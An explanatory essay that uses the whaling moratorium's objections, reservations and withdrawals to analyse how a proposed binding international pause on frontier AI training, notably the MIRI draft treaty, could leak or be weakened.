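# How a binding pause on frontier AI could leak through opt-outs and research exemptions: lessons from the whaling moratorium

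## The 1982 whaling ban and the proposed pause on frontier AI

In 1982 the International Whaling Commission (IWC), which regulates whaling under a 1946 treaty, adopted a moratorium on commercial whaling. It set the catch limit at zero from the 1985/86 season onward and is still in force. Several states continued whaling, largely lawfully, because the treaty lets a member refuse a new rule, license its own nationals to kill whales for research, or leave.

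A pause on frontier AI would be a binding international agreement to halt work on the most capable general-purpose AI models until certain conditions hold. No such agreement exists. Its advocates fear that developers may soon build artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far better than people at every kind of thinking, before anyone knows how to control it. Like the whaling ban, a pause would forbid something that a few capable states and their companies would like to keep doing, and it would rely heavily on those same states to police it. Four decades of records show how whaling states behaved under their ban.

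### The Whaling Convention

Governments concluded the International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling in Washington on 2 December 1946. The text, as given in the Centre for International Law's *1946 International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling* (1946), has only eleven articles. Its preamble recalls the over-fishing of one area and one species after another, then states the aim of conserving whale stocks and "thus mak[ing] possible the orderly development of the whaling industry". The treaty was meant to manage an industry, and its clauses make most sense when read that way. Whalers caught about 2.9 million whales in the twentieth century, including nearly 70,000 a year in the 1960s, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *69th Meeting of the International Whaling Commission (IWC69)* (2024).

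The treaty's articles set the permanent rules on who may join, how members vote, who prosecutes offenders and how a state leaves. The whaling rules are in an annex called the Schedule, which lists protected species, open and closed seasons, sanctuaries, size limits and the maximum catch for each stock. Article I makes the Schedule an integral part of the treaty, so its rules bind governments as treaty law. The treaty separates the two because catch limits need frequent revision, and the Commission can revise the Schedule by a vote at a meeting, without governments having to ratify a new treaty.

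The Commission had 88 members in September 2024, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin. Each member has one vote, even if it has no whaling fleet. Ordinary decisions need a simple majority, while changes to the Schedule need three-quarters of the members voting. Under Article V, an amendment must also be based on scientific findings and take account of the interests of whalers and of people who buy whale products. It may not allocate quotas to particular ships or land stations.

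The Scientific Committee, a body of up to 200 whale biologists, many of them nominated by governments, makes recommendations to the Commission, which decides. Paragraph 10 of the Schedule sets out how the Committee's advice was supposed to become catch limits. The consolidated text, the International Whaling Commission's *International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling, 1946, Schedule* (2018), classifies stocks by how far they are from the population size that gives the maximum sustainable yield (MSY), the largest catch a stock can replace year after year. For a stock at or above that size, whalers may take up to 90 per cent of the MSY. Below that size, the limit falls by a tenth of its full value for every one per cent of shortfall. If a stock's MSY is 1,000 whales a year, the limit is 900 whales when the stock is at that size, 450 when it is 5 per cent below, and zero when it is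 10 per cent below. Any stock smaller than that is a "Protection Stock", closed to commercial whaling.

The Schedule already had a way to stop the hunting of depleted stocks, one at a time and on biological grounds. In 1982 the Commission added a single rule for all stocks on top of this system.

### Paragraph 10(e)

The moratorium is a single sub-paragraph of the Schedule, paragraph 10(e), which overrides the rest of paragraph 10, including the stock-by-stock formula. It sets "catch limits for the killing for commercial purposes of whales from all stocks" at zero, starting with the 1985/86 pelagic season (whaling on the high seas, usually with factory ships) and the 1986 coastal season. It also provides for a review by 1990 at the latest.

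The 1982 whaling ban passed by 25 votes to 7, with 5 abstentions (Caron 1995, *The International Whaling Commission and the North Atlantic Marine Mammal Commission*). Brazil, Iceland, Japan, Norway, Peru, South Korea and the Soviet Union voted no. Chile, China, the Philippines, South Africa and Switzerland abstained.

The vote was closer than it looks. The treaty requires three-quarters of the members that vote, so abstentions don't count, and the proposal passed with 25 of 32 votes (78 per cent) when it needed 24. If just two of the five abstainers had voted no, it would have failed with 25 of 34 (73.5 per cent). The majority also included many states with no whaling industry to lose, while the countries that did most of the remaining whaling voted against it. A rule passed this way is legally binding even though it has very little consent from those it is meant to stop.

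Sources differ on when the ban "took effect". Paragraph 10(e) came into force on 3 February 1983 for every member that had not objected to it, according to the footnotes in the International Whaling Commission's Schedule. Its zero catch limits first applied to the 1985/86 season, so many accounts, including the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's, give 1986. Whalers therefore had three more pelagic seasons under ordinary quotas after the vote before the zero limits applied.

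What the new paragraph did was change numbers. It set catch limits to zero, and only for killing "for commercial purposes", which left the separate limits for aboriginal subsistence hunting in paragraph 13 alone. It didn't touch the articles of the treaty, and it couldn't have done so. The Commission's power of amendment under Article V reaches the Schedule and stops there, so changing an article takes a fresh agreement among the governments. Three clauses written in 1946 for a quota system thus carried over, unaltered, into a regime of prohibition:

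- Article V, under which a member that objects in time is not bound by an amendment;
- Article VIII, under which a government may license its nationals to kill whales for science "notwithstanding anything contained in this Convention";
- Article XI, under which any member may leave with six months' notice.

Such clauses do modest damage in a quota system. A country that objects to a limit of 900 whales and takes 1,000 exceeds it by about a tenth. When the limit is zero, every whale taken under an opt-out is one the rule was meant to protect.

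### What an AI pause would restrict

Developers train a frontier model by having a computer process a vast amount of data and adjust the model's parameters, often hundreds of billions of them, until the model performs well. Running the finished model to answer questions or carry out tasks is called inference. Proposals for a pause mostly target training, because it produces new capabilities, and would let people keep using existing models.

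The most detailed such proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI is a nonprofit which holds that superintelligence built with present methods would most likely end in catastrophe. Scher and colleagues say they would prefer to limit AI systems by what the systems can do. But nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, and a dangerous model may already exist by the time anyone measures them. The amount of calculation used in training is only a rough measure of ability, but a developer can estimate it beforehand and an inspector can check it. It is counted in floating-point operations (FLOPs), each roughly one addition or multiplication.

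Calculation also needs hardware, which most proposals try to control. Frontier training takes thousands of specialised chips that are expensive, draw a great deal of power and come through a narrow supply chain. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, NVIDIA designs most AI chips, and the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes them with machines that come exclusively from the Dutch company ASML. A warehouse of chips with its own electricity substation is harder to hide than code, which can cross a border unseen.

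Even people who favour having the option of a pause disagree about how much control this gives. *When AI builds itself*, a report published on 4 June 2026 by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, calls training runs "far easier to conceal than missile silos" and notes that their inputs have many other uses. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) adds that thousands of start-ups, university laboratories and open-source groups also work on AI, so no pause could cover everyone. That second objection is weaker than it sounds as long as dangerous training needs thousands of chips, because a start-up without them isn't a frontier developer.

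It gets stronger if the need for chips shrinks, and that need has been shrinking. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP today would take less than 10^22 in a little over four years. Some advances bring larger savings at once. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, is credited with a 7.2-fold saving by itself. A limit on computation alone would therefore weaken over time, which is the main reason the MIRI proposal also restricts research, a step it calls "normally a bad idea".

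### The MIRI draft

The proposal includes a full example treaty of fifteen articles, here called the MIRI draft. Its core is a set of thresholds, and its drafters describe the numbers as best guesses that negotiators would have to revise.

| Activity | Rule in the MIRI draft |
|---|---|
| Training up to 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval needed |
| Training between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Advance report, approval and monitoring |
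| Post-training above 10^23 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Training above 10^24 FLOP (the Strict Threshold) | Prohibited unless specifically exempted |
| Clusters above 16 H100-equivalents | Registration and monitoring in declared facilities |

Post-training means further training of a model after its initial training. The draft also counts any training of a model that predates the treaty as post-training. This matters because, by the drafters' count, 50 to 100 models had passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and the parameters of many are public. Nobody can recall the public ones, but a treaty can still forbid large improvements to them.

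The Strict Threshold is below the frontier. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from the end of 2024, took about 3×10^24 FLOP to train. MIRI estimates that about 30 models were above 10^25 FLOP as of 2025, the first of them GPT-4. The draft would therefore limit new training to a scale that leading developers passed years ago. The drafters want this margin as a buffer against better algorithms.

In the monitored band between 10^22 and 10^24, a government must report each training run before it starts and give inspectors supervised access to the code and data. On-site inspectors from both the United States and China must approve the run in writing, and the run may use only techniques from an approved list. Article II presumes that unauthorised development that breaks the limits is an attempt to build superintelligence, so an accuser needn't prove the developer's intent.

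Under the chip rules, any cluster with more capacity than 16 NVIDIA H100 processors must be kept in a declared facility open to inspection. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and that is roughly the capacity a well-funded university laboratory owns. Governments have 120 days after the treaty takes effect to find and register all such clusters within their borders, and must then update the register at least every 90 days.

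The cluster limit helps enforce the training limits. Sixteen H100s at full rated speed perform about 1.6×10^16 operations a second, so they reach 10^22 operations in about a week and 10^24 in about two years. Someone hiding just under the registration limit would therefore need about two years of unbroken running, and longer in practice, to cross the Strict Threshold on one cluster. The post-training limit is less well protected, since the same hardware reaches 10^23 operations in about ten weeks.

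Article VIII would limit research on better methods for training general-purpose AI, ways of spreading training over many small sites, and improvements in the design or manufacture of AI chips. Some of this work would be "controlled", meaning allowed under supervision, and some would be prohibited. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted as long as it doesn't advance general abilities.

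Two bodies run the system. The Executive Council starts with two members, the United States and China, and can act only when its members agree. The Coalition Technical Body is the expert agency that tracks chips, monitors training, keeps the list of approved techniques and proposes changes to the limits. The Council appoints the agency's Director-General for four years. In an emergency, the Director-General can tighten a threshold immediately, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it. Either Council member can veto any decision of the agency. Other parties may recommend amendments, but the Council can ignore them.

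This is nearly the reverse of the whaling arrangement. In the IWC, a broad majority of mostly non-whaling states outvoted the whaling states, which then had legal ways to keep whaling. In the MIRI draft, the two countries with the most to give up write the rules, and nothing changes unless both agree. This design would probably get much better compliance from those two countries, but it gives everyone else less reason to feel bound.

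The draft concentrates on training because its drafters judged in August 2025 that existing models were not obviously capable of speeding up the creation of superintelligence just by being used. That premise looks much weaker now. Anthropic reports that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged. In one experiment, Claude-based agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. They closed 97 per cent of the gap between the worst and best expected results, while two human researchers had closed 23 per cent in about a week. People had chosen the problem and the scoring, however, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models. Scher and colleagues had themselves warned that once AI can substantially automate AI development, controls have to cover inference too and become more invasive.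 A treaty negotiated now would presumably include such controls from the start.

### Who wants a pause, as of December 2026

No treaty to pause frontier AI exists. The MIRI draft is an example text from a think tank, which says the political will for it is absent.

There are, however, a growing number of appeals, and they differ in what they would ban. The superintelligence statement of October 2025, which gathered tens of thousands of signatures, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. More than sixty civil society organisations and experts want a moratorium on frontier AI as such, not only superintelligence, according to the Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*.

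In its June report, Anthropic says it wants the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily halting frontier development, a more guarded position than much of the coverage suggested. The company expects that it would slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. For that to happen, several well-resourced laboratories in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would need a way to check on the others. According to the report, a credible pause must also specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. The 1982 whaling moratorium specified its trigger, only partly specified what would lift it, and left much of the adjudication to each government. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to build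 the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, but doesn't yet ask anyone to stop.

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in the US Congress. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, describes a ban on superintelligence, a pause on advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules in place, and prison terms of up to 20 years. The bill sets a much lower threshold for superintelligence than the MIRI draft does. Its definition includes AI that only matches human performance across a broad range of tasks, while the MIRI definition requires the ability to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The bill would be domestic law, but it would also commit the United States to seeking international agreements. It has not passed, and Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders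 unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considered it unlikely to get through a Republican-controlled Congress.

The day after the bill's launch, the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, responded to world leaders who had called at the UN General Assembly for restraint in the superintelligence race. In the group's *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) welcomed the calls for pacing and coordination and said the situation needed practical solutions.

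The most important opponent is the US government, because the MIRI draft has no Executive Council without it. President Trump has resisted calls for more oversight, which by September had put him at odds with the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, Cappelletti reported. Fudan University's account of how Anthropic's report was received collects the other objections. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using talk of risk to suppress cheaper open-source rivals. OpenAI said that elected governments, not any single company, should set the pace of development. Gary Marcus and Yann LeCun, two prominent sceptics of current AI methods, denied that self-improving AI is close. The Fudan analysis itself emphasises Anthropic's stock-market filing three days before the report, and expresses doubt that anyone could verify a pause.

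Most of these objections concern whether governments will ever agree to a pause. CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) cites an expert who thinks a slowdown could be harder to negotiate than the nuclear arms treaties of the Cold War. The doubt about verification would remain even after governments signed an agreement. The whaling record is about that later stage, when the rule is in force and some of those it covers don't want it.

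### Where such a ban can leak

Leakage means restricted activity that continues despite a ban, whether lawfully or not. The whaling regime has six channels for it. A member can lodge an objection and stay in the treaty without being bound by the new rule, as Norway did. A state can attach a reservation when it joins, as Iceland did when it returned in 2002. A government can issue research permits to its own whalers, as Japan did for three decades. Other exemptions allow particular users or purposes, mainly subsistence hunting in the case of whaling; for AI, the likely exemptions are defence and approved applications such as medicine. Violations can also go undetected or unpunished, a real possibility under a treaty that leaves prosecution to the offender's own government. Finally, a state can withdraw, as Japan did in 2019.

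## Objections: staying in the treaty while refusing the ban

Norwegian whalers kill several hundred minke whales a year and sell the meat. Norway belongs to the IWC, but the hunt does not violate the Whaling Convention because Norway objected to the moratorium within the deadline set by Article V(3).

### How an objection takes effect

Once three-quarters of the voting members have adopted an amendment, the Commission notifies every member government. In the treaty text published by the Centre for International Law, the procedure then runs like this:

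1. If no government objects within ninety days of the notification, the amendment takes effect for everyone.
2. A single objection within those ninety days delays the amendment for all governments by another ninety.
3. Any other government may object during the second period. If an objection arrives in that period, the others have at least thirty days from its receipt to follow.
4. The amendment then binds every member except the objectors. It starts to bind an objector only when that government withdraws its objection.

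The longest possible wait is 210 days, which happens when an objection arrives on the last day of the second period.

The extra time in steps 2 and 3 protects a government whose rival opts out. The government may have accepted a lower catch because it expected its rival to accept one too, and the extra time lets it reconsider.

Australia used the procedure early. At Cape Town in July 1951, the Commission adopted a set of amendments, including a sub-paragraph that limited the sperm whale season for land stations to eight continuous months in any twelve. According to the secretary's letters to governments, printed in the International Whaling Commission's *Amendments To The Schedule To The Above-Mentioned Convention* (1951), Australia's objection to the sperm whale rule arrived on 13 November, four days before the window closed. The other amendments came into force on 18 November, but the objection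 delayed the sperm whale rule for every member until 20 February 1952. No other government objected in the meantime, and Australia kept its objection. On 21 February the secretary wrote that the rule now bound all governments "with the exception of Australia".

A government can object under Article V without giving a reason, offering a substitute measure or renewing the objection later, and no court or committee reviews the objection. But it must object within the window, and it can't reinstate an objection it has withdrawn.

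### The objections of 1982

Seven members voted against the moratorium, and four of them then objected to it: Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union. The ban came into force in February 1983, about half a year after the July vote, which fits two ninety-day periods rather than one. Brazil, South Korea and Iceland had also voted no, but they let the window close, so the ban bound them. (Iceland later left the IWC and came back with a reservation.)

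Of the four countries that objected, Peru withdrew its objection in 1983, and Japan did so in 1987 after the United States threatened Japan's access to American fishing grounds. Japan then needed a different legal basis for whaling. The Soviet Union stopped commercial whaling in 1987 but kept its objection, which Russia inherited. Russia could therefore still license a commercial hunt without breaking the moratorium, more than forty years after the vote.

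Norway kept its objection to the moratorium and has used it. It had to object a second time in 1985, when the Commission classed the minke whales of the north-east Atlantic as a Protection Stock, which would have closed the hunt even without the moratorium. An objection covers only one amendment, so a state that wants to stay outside a rule has to watch for any later amendment that would have the same effect.

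### Why treaties have such clauses

A treaty that lets a majority change its rules has to settle whether the changes bind the states that opposed them. Hurd's *Almost Saving Whales* compares the Whaling Convention with two other treaties on this point. Amendments to the UN Charter are hard to pass, but they bind every member, including those that opposed them. The Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court lets dissenters opt out of changes to some crucial clauses. The Whaling Convention lets them opt out of any change to the Schedule.

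The whaling states had a good deal of bargaining power in 1946 because, under Article X, the treaty could not enter into force until six governments had ratified it, including Norway, the Netherlands, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. Without the right to object in Article V(3), each of them would have had to accept in advance any catch limit that three-quarters of the members might adopt decades later, and no government with a whaling fleet was likely to sign such a treaty.

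Without the objection clause, a state that refused the 1982 ban could still have kept whaling by leaving the treaty. It could have given notice by 1 January 1983 and left on 30 June, more than two years before the first zero catch limits applied. The clause let refusing states go on whaling as members, which meant they had to report their catch figures and each had a seat on the Scientific Committee.

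Scholars of treaty design describe this as a trade-off between participation (how many states join, and which ones) and depth (how far the treaty makes them depart from what they would have done anyway). The economist Scott Barrett argued in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that because no world government enforces treaties, a treaty holds only if each member is better off inside than outside. When states are strongly tempted to leave the effort to others, negotiators tend to end up with a few states doing a lot or many states doing little.

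Barbara Koremenos, a political scientist, studied a random sample of 234 agreements for *The Continent of International Law* (2016). She treats flexible clauses as a kind of insurance. Governments can't foresee how a treaty will turn out for them, and they commit more readily if they can adjust. In *Exiting Treaties* (2005), the legal scholar Laurence Helfer likewise argued that easy exit clauses attract members and may let negotiators write stricter rules, but that they later give every member a reason to doubt that the others will keep to those rules.

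The moratorium fits this account fairly well. The majority could pass a total ban because it didn't need the whaling states to agree, and the whaling states could tolerate the vote because they could opt out. Participation and depth both looked high on paper, but the ban required no change from a state that objected.

An objection does more damage when members restrain themselves only because others do. A Norwegian hunt doesn't endanger the Netherlands or give it any reason to start whaling again. But the two leading countries in frontier AI would each accept a pause largely on condition that the other stops. If one objected, the other would very probably use the extra ninety days to object too.

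### Norway inside the treaty

The best argument for letting objectors stay in the treaty is that membership restrains them even when the ban doesn't. Norway is the obvious test because it has whaled under an objection for more than thirty years.

The early years support the argument up to a point. Norway could lawfully have kept whaling, but the government suspended the minke hunt after the 1987 season. According to the Institute of Marine Research, the state body that advises Norway on catches, the government then set up a research programme on marine mammals, partly to find out whether the stock could support a hunt. Norway took a scientific quota in 1992 and resumed commercial whaling in 1993. It is hard to say how much of this restraint came from membership, since the United States was also threatening Norway with trade measures.

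The pause also led to better surveys for counting whales and to the Revised Management Procedure (RMP), a formula from the IWC's Scientific Committee that calculates catch limits from population estimates and past catches. The Commission endorsed the RMP in 1994 but has never used it because members could not agree on an inspection system to go with it, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin.

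The IWC developed the formula to replace the moratorium. Norway, the only country that hunts under an objection to the moratorium, applies the formula anyway. Its scientists have surveyed the whales in six-year rounds since 1995 and submit their estimates to the Scientific Committee for approval, according to the Institute of Marine Research.

IWC members voted 18 to 6 to uphold the moratorium around the time Norway resumed whaling. *International Consequences of Norway's Decision to Allow the Resumption*, a law article, finds that the resumption was still lawful and adds that the Scientific Committee had judged the North Atlantic minke stocks to be in no immediate danger. The Norwegian government's *Whaling* likewise says, "We are not ignoring the so-called moratorium", but maintains that Norway objected to it and is not bound by it.

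Norway's recent quotas are less reassuring. They have risen quickly, mostly because the government lets whalers carry over what they failed to catch in earlier years. The quota rose from 1,157 whales in 2024 to 1,406 in 2025 (High North News, 2025) and 1,641 in 2026. The Institute of Marine Research had recommended the 2026 figure, which included unused quota from 2022 to 2025. Norway's own advisory committee on marine mammals declined to support it. The committee preferred to carry over only the unused quota from 2025, for a total of 1,152, according to a report from the Institute. Nobody outside Norway could overrule the government's choice of the higher number.

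In practice, neither number limited the hunt. Ten vessels killed 429 whales in 2025, according to *Norway raises its 2026 whaling quota*, an article by the British whale charity ORCA. Whalers killed 418 in the season that ended in September 2026, about a quarter of the quota, according to *Norští rybáři ulovili za letošní sezonu 418 plejtváků malých* (2026), from the Czech news site Ekolist.cz. Norwegian whalers last filled their quota in 2001, likely because far fewer Norwegians eat whale meat than used to. If demand recovered, whalers could lawfully take almost four times as many whales without any new international decision.

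Critics see little restraint in this. The Animal Welfare Institute, an American campaign group, accuses Norway of setting its own quotas with "unapproved science". The Scientific Committee does approve the population estimates, but the government decides how to turn them into a quota, including how much to carry over. Several campaign groups also noted, in a report covered by Newsinenglish.no, that the IWC had made no formal comment on Norway's whaling for many years, while Iceland and Japan took most of the criticism. An objection may shield a country from political pressure as well as exempt it from the ban.

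Membership seems to have affected how Norway counts its whales and calculates its quota much more than how many it kills. Even the effect on counting and quotas is uncertain, since Norway might have used the same science to defend its hunt if it had been outside the IWC. Hurd sees somewhat more influence in the law. He notes that whaling states work hard to fit their conduct to the rules, which they probably wouldn't do if the rules meant nothing to them. But he also finds that whaling has moved into a "semi-unregulated space" where each state decides its own obligations.

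Norway's catch is small mainly because few people want to buy whale meat. This is a worrying precedent for an AI pause because demand for more capable AI is unlikely to fade in the same way. A state that opted out of a limit on training would probably make full use of its opt-out.

### Tightening a limit on training

The whaling moratorium needed one vote and so created one opportunity to object, because a catch limit of zero never needs tightening. A limit on training computation would need repeated cuts, because it loses force as algorithms improve. At the threefold yearly gain that Scher and colleagues cite, a limit of 10^24 FLOP would have to fall to about 3.3×10^23 after one year and 1.1×10^23 after two to hold abilities constant. The ban on research in the MIRI draft should slow these gains, but its drafters expect some progress despite it. Under the whaling rule, each cut would be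 a new amendment that governments could opt out of.

Suppose the members of a pause want to cut the Strict Threshold from 10^24 to 3×10^23 FLOP, enough to offset a little over a year of progress at that rate. Suppose also that the treaty has copied Article V(3), and that the United States and China both dislike the cut. The procedure could run as follows.

| Day | What happens under the whaling rule |
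|---|---|
| 0 | Three-quarters of the voting members have adopted the cut, and all governments receive notice |
| 85 | The United States objects, which delays the cut for everyone until at least day 180 |
| 170 | China objects, which gives the other members until day 200 |
| 200 | The cut binds everyone except the United States and China |

Opponents would need more than a quarter of the votes to block the cut, or 23 votes if all 88 members of a body the size of the IWC voted. But a government can exempt itself just by sending a letter. The two countries with the most chips could keep approving runs of up to 10^24 FLOP, while the new limit would bind states that mostly couldn't train at that scale anyway. The delay is also a problem because, at the same rate of progress, a given amount of computation would achieve about 1.8 times as much by day 200 as on day 0.

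The MIRI draft has no objection clause. If the Coalition Technical Body cuts the threshold, the cut applies to every party, and a party that objects can only comply or start the twelve-month withdrawal process. But the United States or China can veto the cut for everyone, however many other parties support it.

The Director-General could instead impose a limit of 3×10^23 immediately as an emergency change. But unless both Council members approved it, the limit would return to 10^24 after thirty days for every party, including those that wanted the cut. A developer could wait until then and use a thousand H100 chips at half their rated speed to complete a run of 9×10^23 FLOP, three times the proposed limit, in about three weeks.

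The draft is unclear about what happens when members don't act. Article XIV lets the agency change technical definitions subject to the Council's veto, so an ordinary cut apparently stands unless a member acts against it. An emergency cut, however, lapses unless both members act in favour of it. Read literally, the draft makes an emergency cut easier to block than an ordinary one, which the drafters can hardly have intended.

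Scher and colleagues defend requiring consensus because it makes the agreement "resilient to short-term pressures to relax thresholds". Consensus does protect against a formal proposal to raise the limit. But a fixed limit on computation becomes less restrictive as algorithms improve, so a government that wants a weaker pause can get one by vetoing every proposal to lower the limit.

The rule that both American and Chinese inspectors must approve each monitored run is a partial remedy. If Washington vetoed the cut to 3×10^23, Beijing could still have its inspectors reject every run above that size, in the United States and everywhere else. Each power can therefore impose a stricter limit than the other has agreed to. I expect them to do this sparingly, because the other side could respond by refusing approvals of its own, and permitted training could stop altogether.

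A simpler repair would be to reverse the default, so that an emergency cut stays in force until both Council members agree to lift it. An overcautious Director-General could then freeze legitimate work for as long as one member declined to lift the cut. The drafters warn of such "overzealous actors", who might impose misguided restrictions. But they also argue for low thresholds because a limit set too high does far more damage than one set too low, and the same reasoning supports reversing the default.

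### Objections with a reason and a reviewer

Some newer treaties keep the right to object but make it harder to use. The South Pacific Regional Fisheries Management Organisation, which regulates high-seas fishing for jack mackerel and other species, works under a convention that came into force in 2012. A member has sixty days to object to a decision, and may do so only on the grounds that the decision unjustifiably discriminates against it or conflicts with the convention or other relevant international law. The member must explain its objection and adopt an alternative measure with an equivalent effect. An independent review panel then examines the objection and the alternative measure.

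A panel of this kind can correct an unfair rule without letting the objector set its own terms. Russia objected in 2013, after the organisation divided up the jack mackerel catch and gave it no share. The panel agreed that this was unjustified discrimination, but it rejected Russia's own substitute and recommended one that would let Russia fish only if the overall catch stayed within the agreed total. Ecuador objected in 2018 that its share was too small, and lost on both grounds. Each panel reached its findings within a few months.

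Such a panel might well have upheld Norway's objection and accepted a quota under the RMP as the substitute. Amendments to the Schedule must rest on scientific findings, and by the early 1990s the Scientific Committee thought that North Atlantic minke whales could support a hunt. Under that ruling, Norway would have had to keep to a formula that outsiders could check, and it could not have raised the quota to 1,641 against the advice of its own committee without defending the figure to someone.

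Substitutes would be harder to judge under an AI treaty than in fisheries, where panels can compare catches in tonnes. A state that objected to the cut to 3×10^23 might offer to keep the old limit but allow only older training methods, or to test each model before release. The panel would have to decide in advance whether that would keep AI abilities as low as the cut would. The burden of proof would settle most cases. Few objections would succeed if the objector had to demonstrate equivalence and follow the new limit in the meantime. If the objection suspended the limit during the review, even one with no chance of success would allow several months of training above it.

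### Adjustments that bind everyone

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, gives parties no right to object to its most important changes. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. But the parties can cut a listed chemical faster or further through an adjustment, which binds all of them about six months after official notice, whether or not they voted for it. They are supposed to seek consensus first. If they fail, a two-thirds majority is enough, provided it includes majorities of both the developed and the developing countries voting. In practice they have always reached consensus.

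Adjustments made the protocol much stricter within a few years. The original text required developed countries to halve their use of the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) by the end of the century. In 1990 the parties changed this to a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the deadline forward to 1996.

The same division would suit a pause on AI. A cut in the Strict Threshold changes a number in a rule that every party has already accepted, so the parties could adopt it as an adjustment. Extending the treaty to something new, such as the use of finished models for AI research, would need an amendment and fresh consent. Negotiators could also write a falling limit into the treaty from the start, for example one that drops by a factor of three each year unless the parties agree that progress has slowed. The limit would then tighten by default, and a state that wanted a weaker one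 would have to argue for it openly.

Trade restrictions may help explain why governments accepted a rule under which others could outvote them. Barrett credits these restrictions with much of the protocol's success. Parties could not trade the controlled chemicals with non-parties, so staying out was costly, and it became costlier as more countries joined. Substitutes for CFCs also turned out to be affordable. The MIRI draft would create a similar incentive by denying AI chips to states that don't join. That would probably be enough to get most countries to accept binding adjustments, but it would put much less pressure on the United States and China. American companies design most of the chips, China makes some of its own, and no coalition could credibly withhold chips from both countries.

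## Reservations: joining on condition that the ban does not apply

Iceland voted against the moratorium in 1982 but, unlike Norway, lodged no objection. Twenty years later it gained much the same freedom as Norway by rejoining the IWC with a reservation, a statement that excludes or changes part of a treaty for the state joining it. Iceland has licensed commercial whaling on that basis since 2006.

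### Iceland's exit and return

Iceland nearly objected to the moratorium in time, but in February 1983 its parliament voted 29 to 28 against doing so. Paragraph 10(e) promised a review by 1990, but the Commission rejected the quotas that Iceland proposed in 1990 and 1991, according to Davies (2011) in *Iceland and European Union Accession*. Iceland gave notice of withdrawal in December 1991 and left the following June. Its fisheries minister called the IWC "no longer a viable forum for international cooperation".

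Iceland founded a rival body, the North Atlantic Marine Mammal Commission, with Norway, Greenland and the Faroe Islands. But Davies writes that Iceland had lost much of its international voice by leaving the IWC, and had weakened the pro-whaling side. In June 2001 Iceland sent the United States, which keeps the treaty's documents, an instrument of adherence (the document by which a state joins) with a reservation to paragraph 10(e). IWC members argued over the reservation at three meetings, and the IWC's summaries, including *2001 Annual Meeting* and *2002 Special Meeting*, record the votes.

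| Meeting | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| London, July 2001 | May the Commission rule on the reservation? | Yes, 19 to 18 |
| London, July 2001 | Should it refuse the reservation? | Yes, 19 to 0, with 3 abstentions; 16 members refused to vote |
| London, July 2001 | Should Iceland attend only as an observer? | Yes, 18 to 16, with 3 abstentions |
| Shimonoseki, May 2002 | Should Iceland remain an observer? | Yes, 25 to 20 |
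| Cambridge, October 2002 | Is Iceland a member? | Yes, 19 to 18 |

The sixteen members that refused to vote in London considered the vote illegal, and Iceland agreed. In Scoop's *Statement by Iceland*, issued after the Shimonoseki vote, Iceland argued that under Article X a state becomes a member on the day it deposits its instrument, and that the United States only has to inform the others.

Iceland deposited a third instrument on 10 October 2002, four days before the Cambridge meeting. Davies writes that the vote there was, strictly speaking, on whether the chairman had to follow the 2001 decisions. Iceland voted, and without its vote the result would have been 18 to 18 and the motion would have failed. Greenpeace's *We want to be part of your club* adds that nine of the nineteen votes came from countries whose position was tied to Japanese fisheries aid, though Greenpeace was campaigning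 against Iceland's return.

Iceland needed only 19 of the 37 votes cast that day to rejoin with a reservation exempting it from the moratorium, whereas lifting the moratorium for everyone would have needed 28.

### The promises in the reservation

In the October instrument, Iceland undertook not to authorise commercial whaling before 2006. After that it would hold off for as long as the IWC was making progress on the Revised Management Scheme, the package of inspection and other rules meant to accompany the RMP. This second promise would lapse if the scheme was completed and the Commission did not then lift the moratorium "within reasonable time". Iceland also promised never to allow commercial whaling without a sound scientific basis and effective enforcement.

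The instrument named nobody to judge whether talks were progressing or what counted as a reasonable time, so Iceland judged for itself. In 2006 the IWC acknowledged that the talks had reached an impasse, and Iceland resumed commercial whaling late that year. The conditions delayed the hunt by four years. They may also have made the reservation easier to accept, because a government could vote for it in 2002 without voting for immediate whaling.

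### The law of reservations

Articles 19 to 23 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties set out the general rules on reservations. The convention does not apply to older treaties, but Davies notes that these rules arguably reflect customary law, which binds states anyway.

- **Article 19** lets a state attach a reservation unless the treaty forbids it, the treaty permits only certain others, or the reservation is "incompatible with the object and purpose of the treaty".
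- **Article 20** normally leaves each party to accept or object for itself, and twelve months of silence counts as acceptance. If the treaty founds an international organisation, however, the organisation's competent body must accept the reservation.
- **Article 21** makes a reservation work in both directions between the reserving state and any state that accepts it. If a state objects but still treats the newcomer as a party, the reserved provision does not apply between those two, to the extent of the reservation.
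- **Article 22** lets a state withdraw a reservation at any time without anyone's consent.
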